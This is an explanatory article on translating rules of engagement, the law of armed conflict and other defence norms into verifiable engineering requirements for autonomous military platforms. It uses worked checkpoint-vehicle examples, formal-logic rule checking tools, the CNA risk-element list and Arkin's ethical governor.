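# Deriving requirements for autonomous military systems from rules of engagement and defence norms

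## What rules of engagement are and what a technical requirement is

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent military authority that specify when, where, how and against whom armed forces may use force or take certain other actions, such as crossing a border or switching on a radar. Staff officers and their legal advisers write them for people such as infantry soldiers, ships' captains and pilots. Armed forces now also operate machines that navigate, watch, classify what they detect and recommend what to do, with little minute-to-minute human input. The engineers who build these machines work from technical requirements, which state what a system must or must not do, precisely enough for someone to test it.

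A force that wants its autonomous systems to follow its rules must therefore translate those rules into technical requirements. Besides the ROE, the force must follow the law of armed conflict (also known as international humanitarian law, or IHL), national policy, doctrine, targeting directives and safety rules. "Defence norms" here means these other standards.

Real ROE are mostly secret, since a force generally classifies them at the same level as the operation plan. Public discussion relies instead on a template, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which is an unclassified menu of numbered rules that any country can choose from and fill in. Officers from the British, Canadian and Australian forces and a retired US Navy lawyer drafted it under the auspices of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy.

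### Law, policy and military aims in one text

Cole and colleagues define ROE broadly, as rules that authorise or limit the use of force, the positioning of forces and the use of particular capabilities. The US definition, which appears in the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), is narrower and covers the circumstances in which US forces start or continue combat with other forces. The difference matters for machines that never fire, because under the broad definition a rule about how close a ship may sail to another ship is an ROE.

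Countries also differ on whether ROE are guidance or lawful commands. Either way, missions and tactical instructions come from operation orders, not from ROE.

The handbook's worked example shows how legal, military and diplomatic considerations combine. A naval task force is enforcing United Nations sanctions against a fictional state, Alpha. Ships from a neighbour, Bravo, harass the task force, and Bravo lets smugglers use its territorial sea. The commander asks headquarters for two more rules, one permitting force against anyone who interferes with the mission and one permitting entry into Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. Headquarters grants the first request and refuses the second, citing "pending diplomatic action by the UN Secretary General". The sanctions resolution is the operation's legal basis, and the smuggling is a good military reason to enter Bravo's waters. Headquarters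 refuses for diplomatic reasons, which no engineer could have predicted from the law or the tactics. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US reference work, similarly notes that a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating.

Policy can only tighten the rules in this way. ROE must never permit an attack that the law of armed conflict forbids, though they often forbid attacks that the law would allow. Cole and colleagues give examples: a commander may rule out any attack with foreseeable damage to civilians or their property, or any attack likely to kill children, or may order troops to disable a target and not destroy it. The same ratchet works down the chain of command. A subordinate may restrict the rules he or she receives and may not exceed them, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their standing instruction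 to US forces, likewise require each commander's mission rules to comply with those of senior commanders and with the law. If L is the set of actions the law permits in a situation, and R the set that the ROE permit at each level, then

R(unit) ⊆ R(force) ⊆ R(national) ⊆ L.

A machine that stays within the innermost set of permitted actions also stays within all the others, provided the rules were drafted so that each set fits inside the next. This helps the designer, but it applies only to permissions. The law also imposes duties to act, such as caring for the wounded, and narrowing the set of permitted actions does not fulfil them. Stricter rules also do not always lead to less violence. ROE sometimes prohibit warning shots, which removes one of the steps between a shout and lethal fire.

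The handbook also sets a default, which a programmer would call "deny unless allowed". If the ROE do not address a measure, commanders must assume they have no authority to take it, with exceptions for self-defence and for ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight.

### The layers a designer meets

Anyone who asks a defence ministry for "the rules" gets a stack of documents. At the bottom lies treaty law, and three of its principles recur throughout ROE. Distinction requires forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if its expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. (In self-defence,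 "proportional" has another meaning: no more force than the threat requires. Cole and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and a system that handles both situations needs a separate requirement for each.)

National law and policy are the next layer. Some states cap incidental harm below the legal limit, and some do not let their military do police work. This layer can change quickly. According to the Department of War fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a single December 2025 memorandum on countering drones over the United States replaced about ten older ones.

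Doctrine distinguishes standing ROE, which apply whatever the mission, from mission ROE, which are specific to one operation. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing ROE and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them. In the handbook's scheme, every set of ROE must contain at least one rule on each of five subjects: individual self-defence, unit self-defence, protection of others, warnings, and the carrying of weapons. The rule may be a prohibition. Some mission rules take effect only when a named commander releases them.

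Orders about particular targets and weapons rank below the mission ROE. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes them in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Targeting directives restrict which objects a force may attack and set out how to minimise collateral damage. They may include lists of sites the force must not strike. Tactical directives regulate a type of mission, unit or weapon system, so they may be the first documents in this hierarchy to name the autonomous system.

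The last layer is the soldier's card, a pocket summary of the rules. The model cards in the handbook tell soldiers to fire only aimed shots and to use no more force than necessary to neutralise the threat. The card is the worst text to code from, though also the most tempting because it is short and already written as commands. It relies on the reader's training for everything it omits, and Cole and colleagues say explicitly that cards do not replace training.

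One piece of doctrine already looks like a switch in a program. The weapons control status is a standing order that an air defence commander declares for a given area and time. The U.S. Army defines its three settings as follows:

- Weapons hold, the most restrictive: a unit may fire "only in self-defense", or if a proper higher authority orders it to.
- Weapons tight, the normal setting: a unit may shoot only at targets "identified as hostile" under the ROE in force.
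- Weapons free, the least restrictive: units may engage "any target not positively identified as friendly", again in accordance with the ROE.

In practice, weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unidentified targets. If a drone appears and nobody can tell whose it is, the crew may shoot it down under weapons free but not under weapons tight. By choosing a setting, the commander decides whether the force should rather risk shooting down a drone that is not hostile or letting a hostile one through. Self-defence overrides either setting.

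Small changes of wording matter more in a technical requirement than in an order to a soldier. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on countering drones, turned the weapons-free permission into a command: "Engage any UAS that is not positively identified" as friendly (a UAS is an unmanned aircraft system). A gunner would probably treat the two versions alike, but in software they are different instructions, because only the permission allows the system to hold fire. Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025) reported that the Army issued a new edition of the manual in May 2025. The statuses are still in use. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) counts them among the three tools an air defence commander uses to manage the battle.

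### What makes a sentence a requirement

In systems engineering, a good requirement is necessary, verifiable and attainable, according to *Writing Good Requirements* (2021), a guide from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). Verifiable means that someone can check it by examination, analysis, test or demonstration, so a requirement that a system be "easy" to use does not qualify. Clemson University's *Writing Good Requirements* adds that the sentence needs a subject and an action or result, often with conditions and performance criteria. In its example, an order clerk shall be able to complete ten customer orders in under two hours. NASA reserves the word "shall" for requirements and uses "will" for facts. For each requirement, it also records an identifier, the source document and the verification method. Engineers call such recorded links traceability.

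A usable requirement has an addressee, a condition, a measurable outcome and a test. Wheatcraft (2022), in *Requirements Working Group RWG Status Update*, lists more detailed rules from the same tradition, such as giving quantities as ranges, stating time limits explicitly and avoiding unachievable absolutes.

Compare rule 53 A in the Sanremo menu: "Approaching closer than (SPECIFY distance / range) to (SPECIFY forces / contacts of interest) is prohibited." An engineering requirement that serves this rule on an uncrewed vessel might run like this, with invented numbers:

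> When the vessel's track file contains a contact classified as a State X warship, the navigation system shall keep the vessel at least 2,000 metres from that contact in at least 99 of every 100 encounters in sea states 0 to 4. Verification shall consist of 500 simulated encounters and ten sea trials.

The blanks in the rule are easy to handle, because a staff officer fills them in for each mission and an engineer can treat them as settings that the operator enters before departure. A bigger gap is that rule 53 A doesn't specify who it applies to. Its grammatical subject is an activity, "approaching", and the force has to work out who must refrain from it. The rule also doesn't specify how certain the identification of a contact as one of the specified ships must be.

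The invented requirement also differs from Rule 53 A if the warship turns and heads for the vessel. The rule bans an act, while the requirement imposes a duty to maintain a distance, so a vessel built to meet it would move away from any State X warship that approached to inspect it. By choosing a particular verb, an engineer has added a duty that the rule doesn't contain and that the commander may or may not want.

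The figure of 99 in 100 has no counterpart in the rule. The rule's wording, "is prohibited", allows no exceptions, and a captain who breaks it is held accountable afterwards. A machine with imperfect sensors will break the rule at some rate, so somebody has to decide in advance what rate is tolerable, and the Sanremo menu has no blank for specifying it.

Human readers correct errors in ROE without noticing them. In the sanctions example, the commander asks for rule 20 D. The first paragraph of headquarters' sample reply instead authorises rule 20 C, which was already in force, but the next paragraph gives the text of 20 D. A staff officer would understand that 20 D was meant, whereas a program that took its permissions from the first paragraph would leave the task force without its new rule.

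It is also easy to lose the reasons for a rule when turning it into a requirement. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements v4* (2023) treats the analysis behind a requirement as equal in importance to its wording, but an ROE on its own contains almost none of that analysis. When a commander requests a rule, however, the handbook's procedure requires an explanation of why the force needs it and what would follow from a refusal. A designer who wants to know what a rule is for should therefore ask for the request message as well as the rule.

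### Platforms that do not fire

Most of the public argument about military autonomy concerns autonomous weapon systems. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat the US definition in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as standard. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. They also report that a UN expert group agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems in 2026. Both definitions depend on the system engaging a target. They therefore exclude weapons-adjacent platforms, which find, track, guard, carry or advise in support of the use of force but do not themselves decide to fire.

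ROE bind "the Force", which Cole and colleagues define as the unit or organisation operating under them. They therefore limit whatever the unit does with its equipment, even when it uses no force. Several series of the Sanremo rules authorise no force and instead cover entry into foreign territory, aerial reconnaissance, distance from other forces, warnings, surveillance, sensors and lights.

Several rules of engagement apply to a drone that hovers over a vehicle checkpoint, films approaching cars, warns drivers by loudspeaker and searchlight, and alerts the guards. The reconnaissance rules may set a minimum altitude. The warning rules determine which warnings it may give and to whom. A note to the illumination rules requires care not to blind the driver. The drone also affects the use of force, because under another passage failure to respond to a warning may count as evidence of hostile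 intent (the threat of an imminent attack, which can justify firing first). If the loudspeaker is broken or broadcasts in the wrong language, the drone makes a confused driver look like an attacker, and a guard may shoot as a result.

An evacuation planner is software that picks routes, pick-up points and vehicles for getting civilians out of a country in crisis. It doesn't move anything itself, but its routes cross borders, and entry into foreign territory has its own series of rules. A commander can permit entry for several purposes, including evacuation. Much of the legal framework depends on whether the host state has consented. Under the deny-unless-allowed default, the planner has to treat a neighbour's airspace as closed until a rule permits entry, even if a short cut through it would save hours. The menu also separates advising people on land to avoid an area from ordering them to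 divert, and each needs its own permission. A text message to evacuees reading "do not use the coast road" could be either, so the designers have to decide whether the planner's messages are advice or orders before they write the template.

The last example is an uncrewed surveillance vessel that follows a foreign warship and reports its position. Rule 53 A applies to it directly, as do the rules on territorial waters and active sensors. The handbook distinguishes "shadowing", which is keeping contact with an object, from "marking", which is keeping contact from a position that gives the marking unit an immediate offensive capability. An unarmed vessel on its own can only shadow. If it streams the warship's track to a missile ship over the horizon, the distinction becomes less clear. The handbook also lists "passing targeting information" among the acts that may demonstrate hostile intent,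 so a foreign captain using the same list could conclude that an attack was starting.

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Vestner argues that ROE suit military AI well because commanders can use them to set the zone in which a system works, the tasks it may perform, time checks, the form of human control and the moment when an operator must call a superior. He mostly has in mind new rules written for the machine. But a force that deploys one of these three platforms already has many rules, and an ordinary staff process for filling in the distances, areas, sensors and warnings. Under the U.S. Army manual, US air defence crews even have a rule for a lost radio link, which is to follow the latest published ROE. However, the Sanremo handbook does not specify how certain a classifier must be, how many seconds the drone should wait before it reports a driver as unresponsive, or what order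 of priority the planner should use when the seats run out. The open question is how much of what such a system needs is already written down and how much someone still has to decide.

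## How a written rule becomes a testable requirement

Suppose a force stations an uncrewed ground vehicle with cameras and a loudspeaker, but no weapon, at a road checkpoint. When someone runs from the search area, the vehicle follows them and keeps them in view until the guards arrive. One rule for the post, invented here for illustration, reads, "The platform may not pursue anyone beyond the perimeter without authorisation." An engineer can't yet build from this rule, even though a guard would understand it at once.

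To turn a written rule into a testable requirement, engineers and staff officers have to collect the norms that apply, sort them into prohibitions, permissions and obligations, and define each term by something observable. They assign each duty to a sensor, a piece of software, an operator or the organisation. They then set margins and a default behaviour for lost communications, check the rules for conflicts, write the test, and record where each requirement came from. In practice they don't always follow this order, because they often have to revisit a definition when they find a conflict late.

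### Collecting and sorting the norms

Several other norms apply to the same chase. The mission's ROE may restrict warnings or entry onto neighbouring land. The law of armed conflict imposes duties towards the wounded, a safety regulation may cap speed near pedestrians, and a standing procedure probably covers radio failure. A norm missed at this stage is hard to recover later, because every later check compares only the rules on the list.

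The perimeter rule is a prohibition with an exception. Engineers can write it in temporal logic, where the sign □ means "at every moment":

□ (pursuing ∧ beyond the perimeter ⇒ authorised)

The platform must have authorisation whenever it is pursuing someone and is outside the perimeter. This requirement does not oblige the platform to pursue anyone, so a platform that never moves complies. It also does not permit pursuit inside the perimeter, although most readers would assume it does. Under the Sanremo handbook's default, commanders may not treat an action as permitted just because no rule addresses it, so someone has to find another rule that allows pursuit inside the perimeter or ask headquarters for one.

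The exception allows a commander to authorise a chase, so the platform must be able to receive the authorisation, check it and act on it. Permissions usually become requirements of this kind, which specify what a system must be able to do when told to.

### Tying words to things a machine can detect

"Perimeter" is easy to define as a circle with a 100-metre radius, centred on the barrier. Someone has to survey the perimeter and update the platform's map when the barrier moves.

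"Beyond the perimeter" could refer to the position of the platform or the runner. The difference matters when the runner is at 105 metres, outside the perimeter, and the platform is at 95, still inside it. If the commander wants to keep the platform off a neighbour's land, only the platform's position counts. If the commander wants the guards to let people go once they have left the area, the runner's position counts, and the platform should break off as soon as the runner crosses the line. Suppose the commander confirms that the platform's position is what counts.

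"Pursue" describes an intention, so a testable requirement must define it as a pattern of movement. It could mean holding or closing the platform's distance to a tracked person who is moving away, for more than three seconds. A cruder requirement would forbid the platform to cross the line at all. That is much easier to test, but it would also stop the platform from carrying a first-aid kit to a wounded guard 120 metres away. Either requirement would still allow a zoom camera to follow a runner for a kilometre while the vehicle stands still, which the commander may or may not regard as pursuit.

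The term "authorisation" leaves the most undecided. The rule doesn't specify who may give it, whether a spoken word is enough, or whether it covers one runner or anybody who runs that day. It also doesn't specify when an authorisation lapses, which might be after a fixed time, at the end of the shift, or when the platform loses sight of the person. A workable version would require a digital message from the guard commander's terminal that names one tracked person and lapses after ten minutes or when the track is lost, whichever comes first. The commander has to decide each of these details, because an engineer who filled them in would be making policy.

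All of these terms can at least be tied to a distance, a movement or a message, but other norms are harder to tie to anything observable. In *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis on the Dutch army, Schipper (2025) examined a framework that translates norms into observable, auditable behaviour and concluded that it remains limited for distinction, proportionality and necessity.

Each duty must then be assigned to a component, a person or the unit. The positioning sensor has to report the platform's position and signal when it can no longer measure it accurately. The software compares the position with the perimeter, checks the authorisation and applies the brakes. The guard commander grants or refuses authorisation. The unit has to make sure that someone with the power to authorise is on duty on every shift, because software cannot do this. If nobody on the night shift holds that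 power, nobody can grant authorisation at night, and the platform operates under a different rule from the one the commander wrote.

### Margins and lost links

The platform's position reading may be wrong by up to 4 metres, and the platform needs 6 metres to stop. It therefore has to start stopping when the reading reaches

100 − 4 − 6 = 90 metres.

At a reading of 90 metres, the platform may actually be at 94, and it could travel another 6 metres before stopping at 100. If the software started to brake at a reading of 100 metres, the platform could stop at 110.

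The 6 metres allowed for stopping apply only to one speed and one surface. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so a vehicle moving at 6 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 36/6 = 6 metres. Mud that halves the grip doubles the distance to 12 metres and moves the stop line in to 84 metres. A half-second delay before the brakes engage adds 3 metres at that speed, unless the 6 metres already include it. Engineers can fix one line for the worst conditions or let the line move with speed. At 1 metre per second the braking distance is under 20 centimetres, so the vehicle could advance to almost 96 metres.

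If the line is fixed at 90 metres, the platform cannot reach 19% of the area inside the 100-metre perimeter set by the commander's rule. The commander should know this before the platform arrives.

"Up to 4 metres" also needs checking, because satellite positioning seldom has a fixed maximum error, especially when someone is jamming it. The figure may mean that the error stays below 4 metres 99% of the time. If so, the requirement should state the percentage, and the platform should stop when it estimates that its error exceeds 4 metres.

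Time needs a margin for the same reason as distance. Suppose the platform is on an authorised chase 300 metres beyond the perimeter. At 6 metres per second, it needs 50 seconds to get back. If it has to be inside the perimeter when the authorisation lapses, it must turn round 50 seconds before then. If the commander only means that the chase must end by then, it can turn round when the authorisation lapses.

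If the platform loses its link inside the perimeter, it stays there by default, because nobody can authorise it to leave. If it loses the link outside, during an authorised chase, every option has drawbacks. If it carries on until the authorisation lapses, nobody can call it off. If it stops where it is, it leaves an unattended military vehicle in a road. If it drives home, it does so unsupervised, perhaps through a crowd. The perimeter rule offers no basis for choosing, so the commander has to decide which risk to take. Suppose the commander chooses a return at walking pace.

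### Checking the rules against each other

The list now has a dozen or more rules with different authors, and some will clash. The most developed tools for finding such clashes come from research on SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro et al., 2025) describes a language close to plain English in which lawyers, ethicists and engineers can write the rules. Software translates the rules into a mathematical notation for processes that unfold in time, and a model checker (a program that works through every possible course of events in a model) then checks for problems.

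A SLEEC rule has a base of the form "when this happens, then do that". The author can add a deadline with "within", a fallback for a missed deadline with "otherwise", and exceptions with "unless". In this language the perimeter rule might read:

> when StopLineReached then Brake
> unless authorised

StopLineReached and Brake are events. Authorised is a measure, the language's term for a value that the platform can look up at any moment. Rule writers may also leave a constant blank until deployment, as the drafters of ROE leave a distance for the staff to specify. Getir Yaman and colleagues do this with the alarm deadline in their running example, a firefighting drone. But their tool counts time in whole seconds, and a platform moving at 6 metres per second covers its entire stopping distance in one second, so the braking deadline has to stay in the engineering requirement.

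Exceptions can have exceptions, and their order matters. One sample rule requires the firefighting drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. If the temperature is also above 35 °C, it need do neither, because a likely fire outweighs a bystander's privacy. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), the last exception whose condition is true takes priority. Suppose the checkpoint rule had a second exception, "unless someone is standing in the way, in which case stop". If this came after "unless authorised", it would protect the bystander even during an authorised chase, but if it came before, the authorisation would override the safety stop.

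*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a tool that checks requirements for four kinds of fault: conflict, insufficiency (a gap), excessive restriction and redundancy. The checkpoint can illustrate each of them.

*Conflict.* Take two reasonable rules:

> when IntrusionAlarm then not LeavePost within 10 minutes
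> when LinkLost then LeavePost within 5 minutes

If the link drops two minutes after the alarm, the platform must leave by minute seven but must not leave before minute ten. The rules conflict only if the link fails in the first five minutes after an alarm, which is when an attacker who can jam radios would choose to jam them. A reviewer who read each rule separately would approve both.

To check for a *gap*, someone must first state a concern, for instance that the platform stays outside the perimeter after its authorisation has lapsed. The tool then searches for a sequence of events that obeys every rule but still leads to that outcome. With the SLEEC version of the perimeter rule, it would find one. The platform reaches the stop line with a valid authorisation and drives on, and then the authorisation runs out. Nothing happens, because the rule is triggered only when the platform reaches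 the line. The □ formula doesn't have this gap, since it applies at every moment. Translating the standing ban into a response to an event introduced the gap. A ban in SLEEC must have a time limit so that it doesn't disable an action permanently, and this makes standing bans awkward to write. The experts who tried the language for Getir Yaman and colleagues had to modify some of their rules, and negation was the main difficulty they discussed.

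The tool tests for *excessive restriction* by checking whether the rules leave any way to achieve a stated purpose. For example, a fixed stop line at 90 metres leaves no way to inspect, without asking for authorisation, a car that has stopped at 95 metres.

A rule against unauthorised pursuit onto a highway 300 metres away adds nothing to the perimeter rule, so the tool flags it as redundant. A civilian team would probably delete it, but a military team should first find out who issued it. If a different headquarters issued it and the perimeter later grows to 400 metres, the perimeter rule will no longer keep the platform off the highway, and the highway rule will be needed.

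In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) recommend fixing conflicts first, then gaps and excessive restriction, and redundancy last. A conflict can distort the other checks. For example, a rule may look redundant only because it shares a trigger with two rules that contradict each other.

The researchers also address a weakness in all these checks, which is that the tools treat the names of events as unrelated symbols. If the lost-link rule used "ReturnToBase" where the alarm rule has "LeavePost", the tool would not report the conflict, although no vehicle can return to base without leaving its post. Their own example is a robot with a low battery that must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning. They used a language model, GPT-4, to propose such links between terms, filtered its suggestions for logical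 consistency and left the final decision to the people who wrote the rules.

The evaluations suggest that faults are common. Using N-Check, teams of lawyers, ethicists, psychologists, engineers and others examined 233 rules in nine case studies and found 62 issues, about one for every four rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts to write rules for the firefighting drone and for a robot that helps people dress. Of 17 drone rules (13 from the experts and four samples), only eight referred entirely to things the modelled drone could sense or do. Six of the 14 rules for the dressing robot met the same standard. The researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine future abilities, so these figures aren't failure rates, but they show how easily people write rules that require abilities a system doesn't have. A military legal adviser who has never seen the platform's data sheet could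 do the same.

The researchers also used the tool to check the drone's control software against the sample rules, and it found a violation. One rule forbids the drone from flying home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, in case its operators are standing there. In the violation, the alarm sounds, the battery becomes critical a second later, and the drone flies home. The tool can show the engineers this sequence, but someone else must decide whether to protect the operators' hearing or save the drone.

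Most of this work stops at the design stage. De Sanctis and colleagues write that implementation and testing remain largely unexplored, and they try to address this with an "enforcer", a program that wraps around a running robot and corrects behaviour that would break a rule. The "ethical governor" proposed for armed robots is based on the same idea. The enforcer applied nine rules to a care robot for diabetic patients with negligible delay. It also lets people add or remove rules during operation, which a force would need if it changed its ROE mid-mission. Rules can be limited to a scope, such as mealtimes or training sessions, and in a military system that scope could be a phase of an operation.

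The case studies are mostly civilian, set in places such as care homes, factories and a search for diseased trees. Patients may be confused or stubborn, but they don't usually study the robot to defeat it. People who run from a checkpoint may well learn where the platform stops and wait just beyond that point. The logical checks work the same way for military rules, but the figures for how many faults people find, and how easily they fix them, come from rule sets that don't involve an opponent.

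### Writing the test and the record

With definitions, margins and priorities settled, the stopping requirement might read:

> When the platform's estimated distance from the barrier reaches 90 metres and it holds no valid authorisation, the drive controller shall stop the platform before any part of it passes 100 metres, in at least 99 of every 100 approaches, at speeds up to 6 metres per second on dry ground.

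To check the requirement, a test team could run 300 approaches. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure give roughly 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, provided the runs resemble real service. Some runs should use an authorisation for the wrong person, some an expired one, and some a position reading that is 4 metres too low. The team also needs runs with a valid authorisation, in which the platform has to go out, because a vehicle with a dead motor would pass all the others.

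The last step is the traceability record. For the checkpoint, part of it might look like this:

| Requirement | Basis in the written norms | Who settled the detail | Who or what carries it out | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to stop at a reading of 90 m | Perimeter rule, plus brake and receiver data | Engineers, with the commander's agreement | Drive software | 300 approaches |
| Accept authorisation only from the guard commander, for one tracked person | The words "without authorisation" | Commander | Software and guard commander | Forged and mismatched messages |
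| End the authorisation after 10 minutes or on loss of track | None | Commander | Software | Lapse during a chase |
| Return at walking pace if the link fails outside | None | Commander and safety officer | Software | Jamming during a chase |
| Keep someone with power to authorise on every shift | The words "without authorisation" | Unit | Duty roster | Inspection |

If the perimeter grows to 150 metres, a reader can use the record to trace the change to the stop line, which moves to 140 metres. The entries marked "None" deserve the most attention because, without them, a legal adviser who reviews the platform later could not tell that the ten-minute limit came from a conversation with one commander and not from the ROE.

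### A code that translated well

Civil aviation is a useful comparison because pilots also work under a written code of prohibitions, duties and permissions. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a simulated unmanned aircraft against 23 formal properties. A program called the Executive made the aircraft's decisions. Eight of the properties came from the British Rules of the Air, including two versions of one rule. The other 15 came from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what people expect of a competent pilot beyond the written rules, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

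One of the rules has almost the same form as the perimeter rule. An aircraft may not taxi at an aerodrome without permission from the person in charge or from the air traffic control unit on watch. In logic:

□ (the Executive believes it is taxiing ⇒ the Executive believes it has taxi clearance)

Unlike the perimeter rule, this one identifies who may give permission. Taxiing, lining up and taking off each need their own clearance message. The checkpoint's commander still has to answer questions that had already been settled over a century of manned aviation.

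The rules were also easier to test because many concern quantities that instruments measure, such as feet of separation or kilometres of visibility, and because the aircraft had very few choices. One rule requires the commander of an aircraft to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. Webster and colleagues translated this into a testable duty to switch into an emergency avoidance mode whenever the Executive believes another aircraft is on a collision course, because the design gave the Executive no other option. The same rule would need a much longer translation for a platform with a loudspeaker, a searchlight, brakes and a radio.

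The formula for taxiing concerns what the Executive believes. The proof is strong under the researchers' assumptions that the sensors are accurate, the route planner works and the flight control system carries out the Executive's commands. Such a proof alone wouldn't protect the checkpoint, because a platform that believed it was at 100 metres while standing at 104 would satisfy the equivalent formula. The 4-metre margin covers that case. It comes from measuring receivers, and no proof about the software can replace those measurements.

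The researchers formalised the rule against flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure twice, and only the second version included the distance. The first required the Executive to switch eventually to avoidance after a sensor alert. For the second, they modelled the airspace with one other aircraft approaching head-on and verified that separation never fell below 500 feet, for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in this model, but came within 820 feet in a detailed flight simulation of the same encounter. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. With a realistic turn rate, the model's closest approach was 929 feet, still above the limit. The formal version omits the written rule's exception for flights with the regulator's written permission, and the model contained no people,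 ships or buildings.

Exhaustive checking also found an error in how the Executive stored fuel readings. The Executive received a reading at three points in a flight but deleted the old one at only two, so it could hold two readings at once, one of them no longer correct. Simulation had missed the error because the virtual aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. For a checkpoint platform, the equivalent would be an old authorisation that stays in memory after a new one arrives.

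Even here, some wording was hard to formalise. An aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so", and the logic could express "eventually" or "at the next step" but had no obvious way to express "as soon as possible". The researchers also point out that breaking a rule is sometimes the safest course. Pilots learn when to do this from training and experience. No code contained the airmanship requirements, so the researchers had to get them from people. Their study is a proof of concept on a subset of the rules. It makes a good case that a mature code with named authorities and measurable terms can become testable requirements, and a weaker case for codes without them.

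### 565 questions for a requirements document

ROE have gaps that the Rules of the Air don't, and one way to find them is to start from a broad list of concerns about autonomy. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) compiled such a list in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* at CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre. They and their colleagues read almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including military doctrine, national AI strategies and papers on self-driving cars and facial recognition. They extracted 4,641 concerns, then removed duplicates and any that autonomy didn't cause or that nobody could measure, test or act on. This left 565 "risk elements" under 13 headings, such as command and control or operational audit logs.

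Programme managers are meant to turn each element, a question about an intelligent autonomous system (IAS), into a contract requirement. For example, "Can the IAS recognize symbols" that protect people and objects, such as a Red Cross, becomes "The IAS shall recognize" them. Managers discard the questions that don't apply and divide the rest into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" ones, which are desirable if money allows. Commanders can use the same questions as a checklist before a mission. The contract matters because, as Stumborg and colleagues observe, a vendor that misses a requirement generally doesn't get paid, whereas a policy without enforcement rarely achieves its aim.

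The list would have helped greatly with the checkpoint platform. It includes questions about a switch that disables autonomous functions outside an authorised area, a timer that disables them after a set period, and a way to verify that whoever takes control is authorised to do so. Another question is whether the system can still engage a target that it verified inside an area but that then moved out, or whether it stops immediately. The runner at 105 metres is an example of this case. A team that worked through the list would be unlikely to forget lost links or lapsed permissions.

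Turning the questions into testable requirements means adding measurable conditions and specifying which behaviour is required, as well as rewording them. A system that "shall recognize" a Red Cross might have to do so from 50 metres or five kilometres, in daylight or at night, with one error in ten or one in a million. Unless the requirement specifies the distance, lighting and error rate, a tester has no basis for failing the system. For lost communications, the list asks whether the system can continue its task, hold its course or loiter, return to base, call for instructions on an emergency channel, or destroy itself. A contractor could satisfy every item by building a platform that can do all five, but the commander would still have to choose which one happens.

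For some questions, the desired answer is no. One question, under the heading of preventing loss of control, is whether the system can engage a target that is not on a planned list without validation from a human operator. Mechanically rewriting it as a "shall" statement would require the contractor to build what the heading is meant to prevent. Other questions involve capabilities that were beyond the engineering of 2021 and may still be. The authors expected that telling benign from hostile intentions would need extensive basic research.

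Stumborg and colleagues call the elements considerations, which may or may not lead to requirements. They didn't rank the elements, because their importance depends on the mission. If a programme manager decides not to pay to reduce a risk, the commander who receives the system must reduce it, accept it or leave the system unused. When the team sent its draft to specialists across the US defence department, some objected to elements that contradicted their own organisation's position. CNA has no authority to settle those disagreements, so the team left them unresolved and recommended that the department settle them.

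## Rules encoded as prohibitions, obligations and mission orders

Researchers began putting the law of war and ROE into software long before CNA compiled its list of questions. An early design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built and simulated in 2009 with US Army funding. This program sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the robot proposes lethal force, the governor checks the proposal against stored rules, then passes, alters or blocks it.

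### The ethical governor

The governor stores each rule as a constraint, which is a record with seven fields. The team's own example protects cultural property:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The body of rules it comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether it applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
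| Full description | The text of the law or ROE | Nobody may attack cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | A group, such as proportionality, used to order the checks | Not given |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

The full description and the logical form don't match. The legal text forbids attacks on cultural property, while the logical form forbids attacks on any target near it, such as an enemy truck parked beside a museum. ROE may be stricter than the law, but here engineers rather than a commander made the rule stricter. They also didn't specify a distance for "near", so another part of the program has to set it.

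The governor stores the law of war and the standing ROE in a long-term memory, which contains only prohibitions and can't be changed without special "two-key" permission. It stores mission ROE in a short-term memory. These may be prohibitions or obligations, so only mission ROE can oblige the robot to use force. The active field lets staff switch a constraint on or off for one mission and also records an operator's override.

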